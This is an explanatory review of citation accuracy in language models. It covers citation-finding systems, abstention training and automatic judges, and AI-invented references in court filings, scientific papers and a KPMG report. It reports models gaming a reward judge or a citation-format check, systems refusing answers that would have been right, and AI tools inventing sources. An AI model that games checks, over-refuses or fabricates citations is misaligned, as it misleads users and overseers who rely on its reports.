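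The test somewhat favours clibib, because Rao and Callison-Burch used the same program to collect many of the correct entries, though they compared some with other databases. Users also named the paper they wanted, so the program improved only the form of the reference, and an accurate entry for an unsuitable paper would still pass the test.

### ReCite: deciding where to cite before searching

Huang and colleagues designed ReCite to decide where a draft needs citations before it looks for any. It consists of three small models, each with 4 billion parameters.

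1. A locator marks the places that need a citation and labels each one mandatory or optional. A specific method or dataset is mandatory, while general background is optional.
2. A planner works out what each citation is for, such as comparing methods or supporting a result, and writes search terms.
3. A coordinator searches the Semantic Scholar database and checks whether a candidate fits the claim. If none does, it writes down why the search failed and tries again with new terms.

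The test used the 200 computer science paragraphs mentioned earlier. Under a strict score, a citation had to be in the right place and point to the exact paper that the authors had cited. A lenient score also accepted other papers that a language model judged appropriate.

| System | F1 for place only | Strict F1 | Lenient F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReCite | 89.7 | 39.2 | 55.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 77.1 | 31.8 | 35.8 |
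| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 77.3 | 33.1 | 36.6 |
| GPT-5.1 | 40.6 | 10.3 | 16.6 |

The other models followed the same steps from a prompt, without special training. Most of ReCite's lead on the strict score comes from marking the right places for citations. Among the places it marked correctly, it found the exact paper about 44% of the time, compared with 41% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. It found a suitable paper, which is enough for the lenient score, in 61% of these places, compared with 46% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

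Huang and colleagues tested a version of ReCite that wasn't trained on the purposes of citations. Its strict score fell from 37.5 to 2.8 when they replaced the locator with an untrained version of the same small model. They conclude that locating citations is the foundation of the system. But the untrained model was extremely bad at locating them, so the result shows mainly that a search can't recover from marks in the wrong places. Replacing the coordinator lowered the strict score by only 1.1 points and the lenient score by 4.3.

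ReCite is one of the few remedies that directly train a model to decide whether to cite, but it learned this from authors' habits in 28,006 paragraphs rather than from readers. Its coordinator checks a paper's title, abstract and publication details, which often can't confirm a specific claim. ReCite also works on finished drafts, so it finds papers to support statements that someone has already written.

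### Refusing to answer without a source

Some systems only give answers that include citations. *Citation-Enforced RAG for Fiscal Document Intelligence* (Shanivendra, 2026) describes one for questions about US taxes. It refuses to answer if no passage in its 298 documents is similar enough to the question. Otherwise, a small Llama model writes an answer with a citation in every paragraph. Software checks that the citations are there and correctly formatted, has the model try again if they aren't, and stops after several failures.

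In a hand-checked sample from 55 test questions, the cited text fully supported the claim 94.5% of the time. The test was small and used simple questions about a fixed collection. The system's own checks are also weaker than readers might infer from that figure. A passage about residency rules can closely match a question about residency without containing the answer. A model that must put a citation in every paragraph can pass the format check by attaching a poor one.

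Refusing also withholds some answers that would have been right. *DECLINECRAFT* (2026) tested models trained to decline. One of them, Abstain-R1, declined 87.7% of the time when it should have, with an attempt rate of 73.1%. Gemini 2.5 Flash declined correctly just as often, with a higher attempt rate of 78.7%. *DECLINECRAFT* concludes that this kind of training makes models more cautious without making them better at choosing what to decline. Two other models had learned to answer only if the retrieved documents contained the answer, a rule that also excludes facts the model knows but the documents don't mention.

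A separate checker may do better. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, trained a program to decide which of a model's answers to show. Compared with a filter based on the model's own adjusted confidence, the program raised the share of trivia questions answered from 20.2% to 30.9% and lowered the error rate among those answers from 23.0% to 14.5%. Per 100 questions, that is about 26 right answers instead of 16, with four or five wrong answers in both cases.

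The system still withheld more than two thirds of its answers. Terven and colleagues found no consistent gain from training the model itself to abstain, and consider reliable abstention across datasets an unsolved problem. Their program also evaluates answers rather than sources, so a system that must cite would need another check that the source supports the answer.

### The reliability of automatic judges

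Most of these tests and several of the rewards rely on software to judge whether a source supports a claim. Suppose that 74% of a model's citations are sound, and that the judge accepts 90% of sound citations and 20% of unsound ones. The measured rate of sound citations is then 71.8%. If training changes only the model's wording, and this leads the judge to accept 30% of unsound citations, the measured rate rises to 74.4% even though no citation has improved.

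This is a particular danger when the judge also supplies the reward, because the model can learn to exploit the judge's mistakes. SelfCite is less exposed, since its training signal came from deleting text and GPT-4o only graded the results. Zhang and colleagues used a judge for the reward but measured success against known answers. ReCite's lenient score depends directly on how a judge assesses each substitute paper.

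A judge that works well on one dataset can fail on another. In the audit by Ding and colleagues, the entailment model scored 0.90 on short claims but fell to chance on long answers. BERTScore, which compares the meanings of words, scored 0.91 on the long answers but only 0.69 on the short claims. A developer who knew the results for only one dataset would probably choose the wrong tool for the other.

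Averaging over several datasets didn't solve the problem. Ding and colleagues repeatedly chose the scorer with the best average on three datasets and tried it on a fourth. On average, the chosen scorer scored 0.172 below the best one available. Always using MiniCheck, a program that checks claims against documents, would have reduced the gap to 0.044, but nobody could have known this without labels from all four datasets.

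General language models are more consistent judges across datasets. Claude Opus 4.8 scored between 0.73 and 0.92 on the four datasets, but it cost about 100 times as much and didn't return a usable score for 15% of the items. Its verdicts can also change from one run to the next.

Agreement between such judges is weak evidence that they are right. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.4 agreed with each other at 0.83 but with people at only about 0.47. *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (2026) argues that a majority vote among several models doesn't help either, because the vote still isn't checked against correct answers. Both papers recommend human labels as the reference. Developers would therefore need people to check a sample of the system's own citations before choosing a judge, and again after training,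 since the new model may make different mistakes.

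## False references in court filings and published papers

Many people don't check the citations that language models give them, and some false citations end up in documents that others rely on. Court filings and scientific papers are good places to find these, because cited cases and papers are easy to look up.

### Mata v. Avianca

In 2022 Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca, saying that a metal serving cart had hit his knee on a flight to New York. Avianca asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that he had sued too late. On March 1, 2023, Mata's lawyers replied with a filing that cited court decisions ChatGPT had invented. The judge describes what followed in *Opinion and Order on Sanctions* (Castel, 2023).

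Steven Schwartz had done the research but couldn't practise in that federal court, so his colleague Peter LoDuca signed the filing. LoDuca read it for style but didn't look up any of the cases. Two weeks later, Avianca's lawyers told the court they couldn't find most of them. The court couldn't find several either, and ordered LoDuca to produce copies.

Schwartz had searched for one of the decisions, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, and couldn't find it. He testified that he thought it might be unpublished or hard to access, because it hadn't occurred to him that ChatGPT could make up a case. In April the lawyers submitted what they presented as excerpts from the decisions. These excerpts also came from ChatGPT. The *Varghese* excerpt starts with a claim over one man's death, then switches to another man's complaint that an airline turned him away from an overbooked flight. Its docket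 number belongs to a different case, and it cites several more decisions that don't exist.

Asking ChatGPT for the text of the decision couldn't reveal the mistake, because a model that can invent a citation can also invent that text. Searching for *Varghese* elsewhere should have revealed it, but Schwartz explained away his failure to find the case.

Judge Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000 for acting in bad faith. He also made them write to their client and to every judge whose name appeared on a fake opinion. He wrote that the record would look quite different if the lawyers had admitted the problem soon after Avianca's warning.

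### A count of court decisions

In April 2025 Damien Charlotin, who teaches legal data analysis in Paris, began collecting such cases. His *AI Hallucination Cases* lists decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on false material from an AI system, typically fake citations. It includes some decisions in which the court suspected AI use without confirming it, but an accusation by the other side isn't enough. *Mata* is the best-known entry, but an earlier one dates from May 2023, when an Australian court rejected the appeal of a man who had represented himself and cited fictitious authorities, perhaps with the help of ChatGPT.

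Robert (2026), in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*, reports 2,334 cases as of November 23, 2026. The quarterly count fell from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third. The fourth quarter had 117 so far, and at that pace would reach about 200 by the end of December. Charlotin, who tracks the cases, largely credits better AI models and tools for the decline.

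Some of the decline may disappear as he adds more cases. The database had 1,455 entries on May 17, so it grew by 879 in about six months. The quarterly figures account for only about 700 of these, assuming the second quarter's cases were evenly spread. The rest were probably older decisions that he found late, and he may find more from recent months too.

Charlotin doesn't consider false citations a major problem, because he thinks there are few cases, all things considered. Matthew Lee, a barrister who tracks them in the United Kingdom, disagrees. In *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, Lee (2026) recalls that in February 2025 he knew of two or three British cases and expected better technology to solve the problem. By October 2026 he had 100 entries, though his rules are looser than Charlotin's and he includes suspected and disputed cases.

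Hicks (2026) reports in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* that most of the people involved in Charlotin's cases represented themselves. Lee attributes 64% of his entries to people representing themselves and 18% to lawyers and law firms, with the rest mixed or unclear. In a recent British case, a senior crown prosecutor cited a nonexistent precedent to the High Court. The Guardian, quoted in the blog post *AI 'hallucinations' in court?* (2026), understands that the precedent came from an AI answer to an internet search.

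### A client who lost because of false citations

In February 2026, the court that had decided *Mata* imposed a penalty much harsher than a fine in *Flycatcher v. Affable Avenue*, a trademark dispute. Affable Avenue's lawyer, Steven Feldman, had filed a brief in June 2025 that the judge, Katherine Polk Failla, calls "peppered with false citations" in *Opinion and Order*. According to NYSBA's *Beyond the Mirage*, the opposing lawyers discovered the false citations and told Failla that Feldman might have used ChatGPT or a similar model.

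Feldman then did it again. Law360's *Judge Says AI Errors Show Atty Can't 'Learn' From Mistakes* (2026) reports that Failla's 33-page order covers three filings with nonexistent cases or misattributed quotations. She wrote that neither court orders nor the threat of sanctions had stopped him from filing unchecked AI output. When she let him explain in person, he gave many answers, "only a few of which were true", according to the excerpt in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Lawyer's Repeated Filings with AI Hallucinations Lead to Default Judgment Against Client* (2026).

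Failla entered a default judgment against Affable Avenue because of its lawyer's conduct, so the company lost without a trial. It could presumably sue the lawyer for malpractice. Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K* describes a later order, apparently in the same case, to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered the AI use.

### Invented references in scientific papers

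Courts learn about false citations one case at a time. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (May 2026), Zhao, Wang and colleagues estimated how many invented references appear in scientific papers. They collected 111 million references from 2.5 million papers, most of them from 2020 to 2025, and checked whether a work with each title exists.

1. Software searched for each title in Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex, and matched 95.1% of the references.
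2. GPT-4o-mini removed references that were probably not to academic works, which left 2.33% unmatched.
3. The researchers corrected titles that the software had misread and searched again, leaving 1.54%.
4. They looked for the rest in Google Scholar. They accepted a reference if they found a matching record, or consistent evidence that several papers had cited a work with that title.

Some real references fail even this search, because of formatting errors or because no major database lists the work. To allow for this, Zhao and colleagues used the years before chatbots as a baseline. The share of unmatched references was fairly stable until late 2022 and rose sharply in 2023, and they count only the excess over the baseline as hallucinated. This lets them estimate how many references are invented without identifying which ones.

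| Collection | Papers | Estimated share invented, August 2025 | Estimated number that month |
|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv (mainly physics, mathematics and computer science) | 1,465,145 | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv (biology) | 261,928 | 0.21% | 478 |
| SSRN (social sciences, law and humanities) | 421,698 | 1.91% | 767 |
| PubMed Central (published biomedical papers) | 374,807, a 10% sample | 0.27% | 8,140 |

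SSRN's rate is the highest but also the hardest to interpret. Its two estimates together imply only about 40,000 references for August 2025, roughly a tenth of the monthly average if the collection starts in 2020. Either few records were available for that month, or the two estimates don't cover the same references.

The paper's headline figure of 146,932 invented references in 2025 assumes that the trend up to August continued until December. PubMed Central supplies almost two thirds of the August total, and that part appears to be scaled up from the 10% sample. The figure is therefore a rough estimate. The true number could well be higher, because the method misses false references with a real title and can treat an invented work as real if several papers have already cited it.

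The rise was steepest from mid-2024, about 18 months after ChatGPT's release. Zhao and colleagues suggest that AI search and research agents, which produce citations automatically, may be responsible. Search usually reduces fabrication, so if they are right, authors now let such tools write much more of their reference lists.

Rates of invented references were highest in the social sciences and computer science, where researchers also use language models heavily. Across arXiv's subfields, the estimated use of language models in abstracts correlated with the rate of invented references (r = 0.44), accounting for about 19% of the variation. Individual papers with more signs of AI writing also had more invented references. This pattern would be hard to explain by some cited works being too new to appear in the databases.

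Most of the rise is spread across many authors rather than caused by a few careless ones. On arXiv, the share of papers in which up to a tenth of references were unmatched grew by 3.6 percentage points, while the share in which at least half were unmatched grew by only 0.1 points.

Less experienced authors were more likely to cite invented works. Last authors on arXiv papers with invented references had published 62% fewer papers before 2023 than last authors on comparable papers. The gap was 73% on SSRN and 27% in PubMed Central. Small teams also cited invented works at higher rates than large teams. By 2025, these last authors were publishing about as much as the others, so their papers now make up a larger share of the literature.

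Invented references often list invented authors. When a listed author is a real researcher, that person has on average 69% more publications than authors in comparable real references. The real references in the affected papers also tend to favor prominent authors. This matches the tests without search, in which models mostly recalled famous works.

### KPMG's report on AI

In October 2025 the consulting firm KPMG published *Total Experience: Redefining Excellence in the Age of Agentic AI*, a report on how companies use AI to serve customers. KPMG withdrew it in June 2026 after several organisations disputed its claims about them (Constantin, 2026, *KPMG pulled its AI report*).

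GPTZero, a company that sells a tool for finding false citations, had checked all 45 of the report's references. Its *Chasing the Hallucinations* classes five as accurate. Another 28, a majority, seem to refer to real sources but have paraphrased titles or other false details, and 12 are too vague to trace.

The claims were a bigger problem than the titles. GPTZero marked 12 of the 33 sources it could trace as supporting KPMG's claim, 7 as supporting it in part and 14 as not supporting it. For example, KPMG cited a 2019 press release as evidence that a Japanese railway used AI agents, but the release doesn't mention AI. It also cited a real article about the bank UBS for a claim that UBS uses AI agents in investment advice. That reference would pass a check that the source exists, but UBS told the Financial Times that the claim was "factually incorrect". Swiss Federal Railways, Transport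 for London and NHS Greater Manchester also objected to KPMG's descriptions of their work, according to International Accounting Bulletin's *KPMG drops AI report after false case studies exposed*.

KPMG said that it had removed the report and was reviewing how it came to be published, and that it expects staff to have a human validate content and verify sources. In the statement, which City AM's *KPMG report on AI found riddled with AI hallucinations* reproduces, KPMG doesn't say whether AI wrote the report or its references. GPTZero infers AI use from the errors, since a person would be unlikely to paraphrase nearly every title or to list a company as the author of an article about that company. The inference is reasonable, but GPTZero has a commercial interest in making it.

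The report was online for about eight months. In that time, trade publications and a Czech newspaper repeated its claims, and GPTZero found ChatGPT and Gemini citing it. Someone who checked one of those citations would have found a real page by a well-known firm that supported the sentence it was cited for.

### How courts and publishers respond

Courts mostly hold the person who files a document responsible for its citations, whatever tool produced them. In March 2026, a US federal appeals court fined two lawyers $15,000 each for more than two dozen fake or misrepresented citations and ordered them to pay the other side's legal fees for the appeal. The court didn't expressly find that AI caused the errors. LawNext's *Sixth Circuit Slaps Steep Sanctions on Two Lawyers for Fake Citations* (2026) reports the court's view that lawyers must personally read and verify every citation they file.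 Judge Failla took a similar position in *Flycatcher*. According to National Law Review's *Court Sanctions Highlight Potential Risks of Using Unchecked AI in Litigation* (2026), she doesn't oppose using AI for research and writing but says lawyers must check the results.

UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) mentions a new US court rule that requires filers to verify that the authorities they cite exist and that the citations are accurate. It also warns that specialised legal research tools with retrieval aren't a complete solution, citing a 2025 study by Magesh and colleagues that found hallucination rates of 17% to 33%.

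Scientific publishers have a weaker defence against invented references. Moderators at arXiv, with help from automated screening, reject some papers before they appear. By August 2025, the rate of invented references was 2.2% in rejected papers, 4.5 times the rate in accepted ones. But moderators don't systematically check reference lists, and Zhao and colleagues estimate that 78.8% of invented references got past moderation.

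Peer review removed few of the rest. Zhao and colleagues checked the published versions of 2,241 bioRxiv papers with unmatched references and found that 85.3% of the hallucinated references remained. The figure may be somewhat too high if it includes real works that the databases lack, because reviewers have no reason to remove those. Rates were lower in the top tenth of journals by impact and higher in the bottom tenth, with no clear trend in between.

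Zhao and colleagues cite a GPTZero report of 100 hallucinated citations in papers that NeurIPS, a major machine learning conference, accepted in 2025. Looking up every title before publication would catch many of these, but this check is becoming less reliable because Google Scholar has a growing number of entries for works that exist only as citations in other papers.

### Why these counts are hard to interpret

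A false citation enters Charlotin's database only if someone notices it and a court then writes about it. In *Mata* and *Flycatcher*, the opposing lawyers had a strong reason to look up every case. A reader of a scientific paper or consulting report seldom does, so the number of known false citations depends partly on who was checking. The database also covers the United States better because court information is easier to get there.

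Nobody has counted the valid citations that lawyers and litigants found with AI, so we can't calculate an error rate from the 2,334 cases. Similarly, Lee warns that his percentages don't show whether people who represent themselves make more mistakes than lawyers, since we don't know how many filings each group produced with AI.

These records also provide little information about particular models. Social Science Space's *A Status Check on Hallucinated Case Law Incidents* (2026) analysed incidents up to December 2025 and found that the model was unidentified in most of them. The tools identified in the rest included ChatGPT, Copilot, Claude, legal research products and the proofreading program Grammarly. Even when the product is known, we can't tell from its name which version someone used, what they asked, or whether search was on.

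People also write faulty references without AI. Zhao and colleagues have millions of references from before 2023, so they can subtract the earlier error rate. Charlotin and Lee have no baseline and must rely on admissions, judges' conclusions, and the kind of error to judge whether AI was responsible.

### Comparison with laboratory rates

False references are far less common in published papers than in experiments. Without search, about 15% of the references from even the best model in *GHOSTCITE* were invalid, compared with less than 2% in each of the four collections of papers. Most references in those papers probably didn't come from a model, and authors may have removed some false ones before submitting.

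We can't calculate the models' error rate from the published rate alone. Assuming that nobody removed any false references before publication, a rate of 0.4% would result if models supplied 1% of all references and 40% of those were false, or if they supplied 10% and 4% of those were false. To tell these cases apart, researchers would need to know which references came from a model.

Experiments also can't show whether people will remove false references when they have the chance. Participants in the studies of trust seldom opened links, but they had little to lose from a mistake. LoDuca signed his filing under penalty of perjury, and journal editors and reviewers are supposed to protect the scientific record. Invented references still got past them, so developers can't assume that professional users will catch a model's mistakes.
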